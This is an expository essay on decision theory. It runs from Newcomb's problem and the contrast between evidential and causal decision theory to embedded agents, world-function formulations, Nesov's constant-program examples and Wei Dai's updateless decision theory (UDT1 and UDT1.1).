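# Decision theories that are told how the world depends on the agent, and those that must work it out

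## Newcomb's problem and what it means for the world to depend on an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. In the usual method, the agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. It then multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome under a given option, adds up the results to get the option's expected utility, and takes the option with the highest total. This method doesn't specify what "under a given option" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also wasted effort if he is going to fail, and who therefore doesn't study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely, so the probabilities have to change with the option. It is harder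 to say what sort of connection between option and outcome should change them, and Newcomb's problem is the standard case for showing why.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

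| | Predictor guessed one-boxing | Predictor guessed two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor guessed. Yet people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one nearly always leave with a million. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, reported in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent took both boxes and 31.2 per cent took one.

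### Causes, evidence and policies

Much of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem comes from failing to distinguish what an action causes, what it is evidence for, and what follows from being the kind of agent that would take it.

Evidence first. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state of the world, S, conditional on the action, A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

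Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way the agent chooses, and let dollars stand for utility. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. The evidential decision theorist takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Causal decision theory keeps the sum and changes the weights. Robert Stalnaker proposed the change in a letter of 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print six years later:

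U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) · u(A, S)

Here A □→ S means "if the agent were to do A, S would be the case". The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, q is the right weight to give the million when evaluating either option. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever q is.

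The attraction of the causal formula is easiest to see in a medical case. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes a case in which smokers get cancer more often than other people, but only because a gene disposes its carriers both to smoke and to fall ill. Giving up cigarettes would then be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would not prevent cancer. An agent who put the observed frequencies straight into the evidential formula would give up anyway. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply with Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", according to which an agent who already feels the craving has learned what there is to learn about the gene, so smoking gives it no further evidence. The same reasoning, applied to Newcomb's problem, can lead an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes. The defence relies on the strong assumption that agents know their own beliefs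 and desires well enough.

An action is a single choice. The kind of agent is described by its policy, which maps each observation the agent might make to an action. Newcomb's problem gives the agent only one observation to respond to, so only two policies matter, and the predictor's guess tracks the policy. Agents with a one-boxing policy receive $990,000 on average, and agents with a two-boxing policy receive $11,000.

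These figures match the evidential ones, but the value of a policy is not the same thing as the evidential value of the action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that plays the stock market and sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher, known to be honest and able to predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Otherwise she sends nothing. The message explains this arrangement.

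An evidential decision theorist who receives the message pays, because given the message, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. Before any message arrives, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, since it gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 per cent of the time. An agent that would refuse loses money only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million. The better policy is therefore to refuse, as the causal theorist does. In Newcomb's problem the better policy is to take one box, which the evidential theorist does and the causal theorist does not.

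According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists may grant that a rational person who expected to face Newcomb's problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are on the table. On their view, the predictor rewards irrationality, so the fact that one-boxers get richer is no objection to two-boxing. Whether one finds this reply satisfying depends largely on whether one thinks a decision theory should evaluate an action in circumstances that are already settled, or the policy that helped settle them.

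### Where Savage, Jeffrey and Lewis get the dependence

Both formulas use probabilities worked out beforehand. Vassend observes that if defenders of each theory may justify their probabilities however they like, the difference between evidential and causal decision theory disappears, because either theory can be made to give the other's verdicts. So it matters where a theory gets its account of how outcomes depend on the agent.

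Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, built the way consequences depend on the agent into the definition of an act, which he treated as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth of unknown quality. The act "break it into the bowl" yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Savage saw that a cook might not know what his acts lead to, since perhaps one bad egg wouldn't spoil the rest. He answered that there are then four states, depending on whether the sixth egg is good and whether one bad egg would spoil the rest, and the act again has a definite consequence in each. He thought it obvious that this method works in general, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial.

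In Savage's theory, whoever draws up the decision table specifies how the world depends on the agent before the agent starts to calculate. This can go wrong, as when the student who won't study treats "pass" and "fail" as states even though his own act affects which of them comes about. Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports that Savage's remedy was to require that states be specified so that they don't depend on the act. This helps only if one knows which kind of independence to look for. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* lists three kinds: logical, probabilistic and causal.

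In Newcomb's problem, Savage's formula can recommend either two-boxing or one-boxing, depending on which states the person applying it uses to describe the same boxes and money. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", the agent's choice has no causal influence on them, and two-boxing pays more in both. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate whichever choice the agent makes, the states are probabilistically independent of the choice, though not causally independent of it. Weighting the outcomes by 0.99 and 0.01 then gives one-boxing an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

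Richard Jeffrey removed the need to find independent states. He treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions and put a single probability function over all of them, so conditional probabilities capture the dependence and it doesn't have to be supplied separately. The resulting theory values an act by what Thoma, following Jeffrey, describes as its "news value", which is how glad the agent would be to learn that it had performed the act. A correlation between an act and an outcome counts in full, whether the act causes the outcome or a gene causes both. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) objected that this amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". The theory also requires the agent to assign its own acts probabilities above zero, because P(S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A).

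Lewis's alternative starts from what he called dependency hypotheses. Each of them sets out, in full detail, which of the matters that concern the agent its present acts can causally affect, and in what way. The agent spreads its credence (its degrees of belief) over these hypotheses, K, and evaluates each act by

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K, A)

In the simplest case, Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, each hypothesis is a conjunction of conditionals, one for every available act, stating what would result if the agent chose it. Lewis thought that often only the chances of the results were determinate, so he wrote the conditionals in terms of chances. As in Savage's rotten egg example, this treats uncertainty about the results of acts as uncertainty about which state obtains.

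There are four such hypotheses about the opaque box. It might be full whatever the agent does, empty whatever the agent does, full if the agent one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes, or the reverse. Using the same formula, an agent will two-box if it divides its credence between "full regardless" and "empty regardless", but one-box if it gives enough credence to "full if I one-box, empty if I two-box". Lewis ruled this out by requiring the dependence to be causal. The verdict therefore depends on which hypotheses are allowed and how much credence the agent gives each, and the formula provides no procedure for settling either. Lewis and Stalnaker did have accounts of what makes a conditional true, roughly that its consequent holds in the possible worlds nearest to ours in which its antecedent holds. But an agent with a complete physical description of its surroundings would still have to find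 out which worlds count as near.

### The agent as a program inside the world

Savage's framework extends easily from actions to policies. If breaking the egg into the bowl might lead to a further decision about breakfast, he listed longer acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. A program, by contrast, is the code that computes a policy, and many programs compute the same one. One program might return "one box" immediately, and another might return it after deliberating for an hour. The difference doesn't matter to a predictor interested only in the choice, but it matters in other settings. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others, so the outcome depends on how the agent reaches its choice as well as on the choice itself.

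Programs also make it easy to build Newcomb's problem without a mysterious predictor. Suppose two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, a causal decision theorist values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, and so defects whatever p is. But the programs can't return different outputs, so they either both get 2 or both get 1. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sets out functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a different output, with the output of every instance of the algorithm changing together. An agent using this theory cooperates, but it has to be able to tell which parts of the world are instances of its algorithm.

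*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the general difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sits outside. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and to choose well he only needs to look for the input with the best output. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and it may contain copies of her. She has no function to feed actions into, and the action she will take is itself a fact about the environment. An agent in Emmy's position is called an embedded agent. The world it acts in computes it, and other parts of that world may read or change it.

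Suppose that such an agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world. Its code and inputs then determine the one action it will return. The program still makes a choice, because it produces the action by weighing its options. But to weigh them it needs a value for the options it won't take, which means working out what would be true if a fixed computation had a result that it does not have. This is more like working out what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54 than what would happen if it rained tomorrow. Statements about what would be true in such cases are called logical counterfactuals.

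Neither standard theory works well for actions the agent will not take. If the agent knows that it will not do A, then P(A) is zero and the evidential formula divides zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. Adding a little randomness would keep P(A) above zero, but the best action can then look like a bad one. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Conditional on that action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

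The causal theorist avoids the division by zero. In the version built on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the theorist finds the node that stands for the agent's action, cuts the arrows running into it from its causes, sets it to A and works out the effects. This works even if the agent is deterministic. But someone has to draw the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein note that an accurate description of the world would contain transistors and no single node marked "the agent's action". Even with a good graph, cutting the arrows into one copy's action doesn't change the other copy's action, so the causal theorist weighs outcomes that two identical programs cannot reach.

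Someone who sets Newcomb's problem from outside, with a perfect predictor, can write the missing function in one line: a policy of one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and a policy of two-boxing yields $1,000. A dependence stated in the problem like this is explicit. It is inferred if the agent must derive it from a description of the world and of itself, as in updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal to choose whole policies by their value before any observation. What can a theory establish about which policies are optimal if it takes the dependence as given? What problem does it leave unsolved for an agent that has only a description of a world that already contains the agent?

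## The view that the dependence belongs in the problem statement

On one view, a decision problem that doesn't say how the outcome depends on the agent is unfinished, and whoever poses it should finish it before asking for a solution. A developed defence of this view comes from a 2011 online discussion of "Agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's guess before choosing. According to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, the predictor may guess wrong if the agent's algorithm is too complex, so the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on the decision itself. One participant replied that such a problem is badly posed, and proposed a general form for decision problems in which a predictor can learn what an agent would decide but not how it would reach that decision.

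### Worlds, policies and decision theories

The proposal assigns a type to each part of a decision problem. In programming, a function's type specifies what goes into it and what comes out.

| | Takes in | Gives back |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | the information available at some point | a decision |
| World | a policy | an outcome |
| Decision theory | a description of a world | a policy |

The world function contains everything that affects the outcome apart from the policy, including predictors, coins and other people. It may run the policy once, many times or not at all. Each time, it gives the policy some information and gets back a decision, which may be the agent's real choice or somebody's prediction of it. The world function cannot refer to the agent's choices in any other way. The policy can use only the information that the world function passes to it, while the decision theory works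 from a description of the whole problem.

The author of a problem therefore has to specify the world before there is any policy to put into it. At that point there is no fact about what a particular agent will do, so a predictor in that world can only run whatever policy it is given.

The main argument for the restriction is that without it, comparing decision theories would be meaningless. If outcomes could depend directly on the agent's decision theory, then for any theory, even a ridiculous one, someone could write a problem that only its followers win. For example, an agent might get a dollar only if its source code, read as a number, is prime. Nothing the agent decides affects whether it gets the dollar, so on this view the case isn't a decision problem. In an exam analogy, the world is the question, the policy is an answer, and the decision theory is a method for finding answers. An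 examiner can learn which methods are good by marking only the answers, but not by giving marks for using a favoured method.

### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem the policy receives the same information whenever the world function runs it, namely that there are two boxes and a predictor has already filled them. With a perfect predictor, the world function has four steps:

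1. Run the policy on this information and record the answer as the prediction.
2. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction is "one box", and nothing otherwise.
3. Run the policy on the same information again and treat the answer as the choice.
4. Return the money in whatever the agent takes.

There are two possible policies.

| Policy | Prediction | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | one box | one box | $1,000,000 |
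| Take both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 |

The usual payoff table for the problem has two more entries, $1,001,000 and $0. A policy could reach either one only by giving different answers to the same input, which a function can't do. The argument for two-boxing relies on those entries because it holds the prediction fixed and changes only the choice. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent in front of the boxes is deciding only what happens at step 3. The table doesn't refute that, but it does show that the causal theorist is evaluating something other than a policy.

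The same layout helps explain when causal reasoning is safe. Suppose a world runs the policy on finitely many pieces of information, in a fixed order and never on the same one twice. One can then solve the last decision first, by trying each answer and simulating the rest of the world, and work backward from there, keeping the later answers fixed. This works because changing a later answer never changes how likely the agent is to reach an earlier point. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet the condition because steps 1 and 3 use the same information, so one can't change the answer at step 3 while holding the answer at step 1 fixed.

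The difference between the value of a policy and the value of an action is sharper in counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy needs to cover only one piece of information, "the coin landed tails and the predictor is asking for $100", so there are again two policies, paying and refusing.

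| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who has just heard the request knows that the coin landed tails. Given that, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so the causal and evidential formulas both rank refusing above paying. The $4,950 appears in the table because the world function includes the heads branch, where it runs the policy on a request that the predictor never makes.

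This approach also works with a less reliable predictor, as long as the world function includes its errors. If the predictor is right with probability p about either policy, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p). Paying is therefore better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* takes a different approach to the same problem, with heads and tails swapped. Dai's program runs the agent's procedure, S, and a separate routine called Omega_Predict. The agent has a "mathematical intuition module" that estimates how likely mathematical claims are. It pays if, by the module's estimate, S outputting "give $100" makes Omega_Predict sufficiently more likely to output the same. The typed form needs no such estimate, because whoever writes the world function has already specified that the prediction comes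 from running the policy.

### Finding out what a problem leaves open

Writing the world function forces its author to settle details that a story can leave vague. For example, in one version of Newcomb's problem both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the large box holds the million. The predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one. But the agent might leave the small box on seeing the large one full and take it on seeing the large one empty, or the other way round. The author therefore has to specify which of these situations the predictor considers. The agent has four possible policies, because it can take or leave the small box in each situation, and their payoffs depend on what the author specifies.

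| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Predictor considers only a full box | Predictor considers only an empty box | Predictor requires one-boxing in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| take one | take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| take both | take one | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

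If the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, an agent that would then leave the small box gets the million, whatever it would do on seeing the large box empty. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, the best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it is full. People who argue about the transparent version without specifying which case the predictor considers may be arguing about different problems.

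Problems with copies of the agent have a similar gap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, if the copy runs whatever policy the agent runs, the world function runs the supplied policy twice, and the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If instead somebody copied a cooperative program last week and has left it unchanged since, the other player cooperates regardless, and the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Both are games against "a copy", so the author has to include the rule for making the copy in the world function.

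A problem statement must also specify how the agent may randomise, because the type "information in, decision out" doesn't determine this. Game theorists describe games as trees of moves, in which an "information set" groups the positions that a player can't tell apart, and a policy chooses a move for each set. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses such trees with a single player to model updateless decision theory. In a comment there, Scott Garrabrant pointed out that "strategy" has more than one interpretation when agents can randomise. An agent might draw one complete policy at random and stick to it, or randomise separately at each move. Suppose a world runs the policy twice on the same information and pays $1 if the answers differ. An agent that picks a policy by tossing a coin once never gets the dollar, while an agent that tosses a coin at every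 move gets it half the time.

A complete description of a problem doesn't guarantee a solution. Suppose an agent names a number and receives that much utility. Every policy does worse than one that names a larger number, so no decision theory can return an optimal policy, even with unlimited computing power. But this is a fact about the problem, and it can be established without first agreeing on a decision theory.

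### When the change is only a refactoring

In a rival to the typed form, a decision problem is a program with no inputs. This constant program contains the agent's code, computes everything relevant that happens, and returns the agent's utility. Supporters of this form think it is closer to the truth because a mind runs inside the universe it is trying to influence. The participant who proposed the typed form called the difference a "refactoring", a programmers' term for rewriting code without changing what it does. Any result that holds in one system should hold in the other once the definitions are matched.

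Putting a particular policy into a world function gives a constant program, which takes no inputs. Turning a constant program into a world function requires finding every place where the result depends on the agent's policy and replacing each with a run of whatever policy the world function receives. If the program calls the agent by name each time, a text editor can do this.

For the change to be a mere refactoring, the new function has to give the right result for the policy the agent doesn't have, as well as for the one it has. Suppose a constant program for Newcomb's problem contains a two-boxing agent and returns $1,000. One candidate function returns $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. In another, the opaque box is empty whatever the policy, so it returns $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Both agree with the constant program about the agent's actual policy,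 but the best policy is one-boxing under the first function and two-boxing under the second.

Someone who builds a world can guarantee that the problem statement captures how that world depends on the agent, because they know which parts were meant to follow the agent's policy. This covers nearly every thought experiment in the literature, and for those the view is sound. It doesn't cover a program that someone comes across, which might contain a disguised copy of the agent, or the situation Demski and Garrabrant describe, in which the agent isn't given the environment as a function.

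### Designing an agent and advising one

Abram Demski has since defended a similar definition and explained more fully why a decision problem should be a function. He distinguishes three aims that decision theory might have: advising agents, designing them, and understanding them as they occur in nature. An adviser takes an agent's beliefs and available actions as given, and recommends one of the actions. Demski calls this combination of beliefs and actions a "decision-point". A designer builds a decision procedure, a function that gives an action for every decision-point, and wants to know how well it will perform in use.

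For the designer, a decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility, which is the score, and a world, which records what happened. The function may involve chance. It can run the procedure on any number of decision-points and receive the resulting actions, but it can't read the procedure's source code. The typed form has much the same restriction, but here the input is a general method that could be used in many problems rather than an answer to just one.

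Advising an agent and designing one can lead to different answers when the boxes are transparent. An adviser will tell someone who sees an empty large box to take the small one, since $1,000 is better than nothing. A designer asks how much the agent's procedure earns overall. If the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, an agent designed to leave the small box in that case will find the large one full. An analysis that starts when the agent sees the boxes leaves out this effect, because the predictor has already acted.

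Some philosophers think these theories don't disagree because they answer different questions: causal and evidential decision theory evaluate actions, while updateless decision theory evaluates policies. Demski rejects this view, partly because the designer's definition supplies an account of how an agent following the theory could get into the situation described, which any test of a theory needs. With that account, one can check whether the beliefs that the problem gives the agent match what actually happens to such an agent. Lewis was willing to set aside whether they match because he wanted a theory that could also advise somewhat irrational agents who lack self-knowledge, but a designer has no reason to build an agent with that flaw.

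Demski's other reason draws on what makes something in nature a single agent. An animal's organs and habits mostly serve common purposes, and he thinks an agent's decisions should too, so good advice shouldn't set one decision against another. In counterfactual mugging, advice to refuse on tails costs the same agent $10,000 on heads. This argument works only if the agent cares about both branches. Demski allows that an agent might care only about the world it turns out to be in, and such an agent may reasonably refuse.

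Demski acknowledges a drawback of the designer's approach. Updateless decision theory gives an optimal procedure for each problem in which the agent's beliefs fit the facts, but no single procedure that is optimal for all of them. Comparing policies requires a prior (the probabilities before any observation), but a decision-point contains only the agent's current beliefs. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. Paying is then worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, a loss of $89.90, so refusing is better. After tails, an agent whose beliefs cover only how the coin landed has the same beliefs whether or not the coin was fair. A procedure that uses only the decision-point must therefore give the same answer in both problems, and it will be wrong in one of them.

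The 2011 proposal avoids this difficulty because its decision theory takes the whole description of the world as input, including the odds of the coin. Demski's procedure takes only the decision-points, so it must include the prior itself. Causal and evidential decision theory don't need a prior, although causal decision theory needs causal information instead. Demski thinks this is a minor drawback for agents that already have a prior, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that begins with probabilities for every computable environment. Another possible remedy is to include the prior in the agent's beliefs at each decision-point. Either way, someone has to decide what the prior should contain, including which mathematical truths an agent should know before it observes anything.

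## The view that the agent must work out the dependence

If nobody designed the world for an agent, there may be no one to tell it which parts of that world depend on its policy. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) argued that a decision problem should consist of only a definition of the agent and a definition of the world, and that working out how the world depends on the agent is part of solving the problem. Nesov also thought that stating the dependence in advance could lead an agent to the wrong answer, and used three short programs for Newcomb's problem to show how.

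### Three programs for Newcomb's problem

All three involve agent(), a constant program that returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The simplest, world(), comes from Vladimir Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it. It has no inputs and three steps:

1. Put $1,000 in the transparent box.
2. Run agent(). Put nothing in the opaque box if the output is 2, and $1,000,000 otherwise.
3. Run agent() again. Return the contents of the opaque box, plus the $1,000 if the output is 2.

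The total is $1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and $1,000 if it returns 2.

Like world(), agent() is a constant program, so one can replace both calls to it in world() with its code. The result is a single longer program in which nothing marks the parts that make the agent's choice, so the two calls are not a parameter, though they look like one.

A reader of the essay asked why the agent couldn't replace agent() with each possible action, simulate the result and choose the action that pays most. This gives the right answer for world(). Nesov replied with the example of world2(), which differs from world() only at step 2, where it fills the opaque box according to the output of another constant program, agent2(). This program is known to return the same output as agent(), but the two may otherwise differ. Replacing agent() with an action in world2() changes step 3 but not the prediction. Nesov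 added that a program called agent3() could make the real choice as well, in which case the world program wouldn't mention agent() and there would be nothing to replace.

The last program, world3(action), does have an input. Step 2 runs agent2(), as in world2(), but step 3 pays out according to the input, which is whatever agent() returns. Let m be the amount that step 2 puts in the opaque box. Then

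world3(1) = m

world3(2) = m + 1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whether m is a million or zero. An agent that picks the input with the higher value will therefore take both boxes and leave with $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but m depends on agent2(), which returns whatever agent() returns.

| | world3(1) | world3(2) |
|---|---|---|
| agent2() returns 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
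| agent2() returns 2 | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent's decision determines both the row and the column. If agent() returns 1, the text of world3 defines the function in the upper row, and the agent gets that function's value at 1. If agent() returns 2, the same text defines the function in the lower row, and the agent gets that function's value at 2. No decision leads to the other two entries.

Nesov recovers the missing dependence by filling in the parameter. The program world3(agent()) has no inputs, and writing out the code of world3 inside it turns it into world2(). The agent then has to forget where the parameter was and look for every way the result depends on its decision. This avoids what Nesov calls "explicit dependence bias", the mistake of favouring a dependence because the problem states it, when others matter just as much.

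Someone who prefers the typed form, in which the world can refer to the agent's choices only by running the policy it receives, would also reject world3, because its prediction depends on the agent in another way. Both sides can agree that world3 describes Newcomb's problem badly, but they disagree about whether its author or the agent should correct the description.

### How an agent can control a constant program

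The code of world2() already fixes its output, so it may seem odd to say that the agent controls it. Nesov explains this by what the agent can know. Usually the agent can't work out what world2() returns, and before deciding it can't work out what agent() returns either. But it can make the statement "agent() returns 1" true, by returning 1. Suppose it has established two conditionals:

- If agent() returns 1, world2() returns 1,000,000.
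- If agent() returns 2, world2() returns 1,000.

It then has a reason to return 1, and doing so determines what world2() returns. Nesov calls such a pair a "moral argument", because proving it justifies an action. Only the conditional for the action the agent doesn't take has a false "if" clause, which makes that conditional trivially true.

On this account, the problem statement only has to define the actual world and its utility. It needn't describe what would happen if the agent acted differently, or how good that would be, because the agent can get these from the conditionals. A one-boxing agent can establish the second conditional even though world2() returning 1,000 is as impossible as 7 × 8 being 54. Nesov proposed this as a way to reduce logical counterfactuals to something an agent can derive.

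Nesov uses the term "ambient control" for an agent's influence over anything whose behaviour follows from facts about the agent's decision, wherever in the world that thing is. The agent has no fixed location from which it acts, and part of its task is to find out what it influences. In world2() it controls the prediction at step 2 as well as the payout at step 3. The influence may also be partial. *Towards a New Decision Theory* mentions a subroutine that returns only the first bit of the agent's output, and another that matches the agent on only some inputs.

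### UDT1 and the mathematical intuition module

Nesov credits Wei Dai with the first scheme in which an agent infers such dependencies for itself. In the original version, now called UDT1, a decision algorithm S can access its own source code, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. Wei Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on X instead of some other output. The "computational consequences" are the effects on programs that call S as a subroutine. The wider class of "logical consequences" also includes effects on programs that call a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S. The prediction in world2() is a logical consequence of this kind.

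The formal statement by McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, has these ingredients:

- a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on
- the inputs X that the algorithm might receive and the outputs Y that it might return
- the execution histories that each program might have, where an execution history is a full record of how the program runs
- a utility U(E) for every list E that contains one history for each program
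- a "mathematical intuition" M(X, Y, E), which is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X

The world programs here don't have to return a utility themselves, because U assigns one to their histories. The algorithm calculates

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

for each output Y, adding over all the lists E, and returns the output with the highest total.

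The result of applying this formula to world2() depends heavily on M. There is one program and only one situation to respond to, so X can be left out. A history consists of a prediction and a choice. One module might have worked out that agent2() and agent() return the same output, while another might not have. The second module gives the prediction "one box" a probability of q, whatever the agent returns.

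| Prediction, choice | Utility | Link found, output 1 | Link found, output 2 | Link missed, output 1 | Link missed, output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | q | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | q |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − q | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − q |
| Expected utility | | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

UDT1 takes one box if its module, M, finds the link between the agent's output and the prediction. If M misses the link, UDT1 takes both boxes, for the same reason as the causal decision theorist. If M gives a probability r that the prediction matches whatever the agent returns, UDT1 takes one box when r is above 0.5005. These agents differ only in M, and McAllister requires only that M's probabilities, for each input and output, are never negative and add up to 1, which is true of all these modules. Wei Dai didn't specify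 how the module works, so the formalism also doesn't specify how far the module can read the source code of the world programs.

Lewis's causal decision theory has a gap in the same place, because his formula takes the agent's credences over dependency hypotheses as given, just as UDT1 takes M as given. Wei Dai did at least identify what was missing, calling uncertainty about mathematics an open problem and the use of expected utility to handle it a placeholder. Another open problem was how to translate what someone wants from the physical universe into preferences about how a program runs.

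UDT1 doesn't update on its input, yet in ordinary cases it behaves as if it did. In one of Wei Dai's examples, somebody draws balls one at a time from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored on its accuracy. If the first ball was red, the best answer for the second is 4/9, which is also the Bayesian answer. UDT1 gives this answer because it infers that its output for the input "red" affects only the runs that begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is red too. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's answer when it loses the coin toss also affects what it receives when it wins, because the predictor bases its payment on that answer. Whether UDT1 matches a Bayesian therefore depends on which outcomes it infers its output affects.

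### From single outputs to whole policies

UDT1 chooses an output only for the input it has received, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes an agent that sees a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. Somebody also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent's module assigns probability s to the agent choosing $10 on tails. Suppose also that s is the same whatever the agent chooses on heads. Choosing $10 is then worth 10s, and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − s). If s is above two thirds, the agent chooses $10, although choosing $20 however the coin landed would pay twice as much as always choosing $10.

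Wei Dai's revision, UDT1.1, evaluates whole policies. In place of a single output, the mathematical intuition receives a policy f, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The algorithm calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every policy, finds the best one, and only then looks up the action for the input it has received. In the coin example there are four policies. Choosing $20 on both sides pays $20, choosing $10 on both sides pays $10, and the two mixed policies pay nothing. The agent no longer has to guess what it would do on the other side of the coin, because the policy specifies it.

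UDT1.1 still has to work out how the world responds to each policy. It will choose $20 on both sides only if its module, M, recognises that the simulation runs the agent's policy. The revision changes M's inputs but does not add any explanation of how M arrives at its probabilities. According to the encyclopedia entry, there is still no proper formal treatment of the uncertainty about mathematics that M has to handle.

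Functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would follow if its decision algorithm had a different output, has much the same gap. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that the theory's creators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, don't explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome on a supposition that is mathematically false, and that they present this as the theory's main open question. The essay suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary supposition because there could be agents like that. This would remove the mathematical falsehood, but an agent reasoning about world2() would still have to decide whether agent2() would also return A on that supposition, which was already the difficult part.

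### Nesov's first reading of UDT

UDT leaves the module unspecified, so readers could take it to be a theory with an explicit dependence. Nesov at first did, when AlephNeil (2010) introduced the theory in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*. That introduction represents decision problems as trees, with separate kinds of branching point for the player, for chance and for predictors that can read the player's strategy. In this setup, UDT is the rule that the player should choose the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree.

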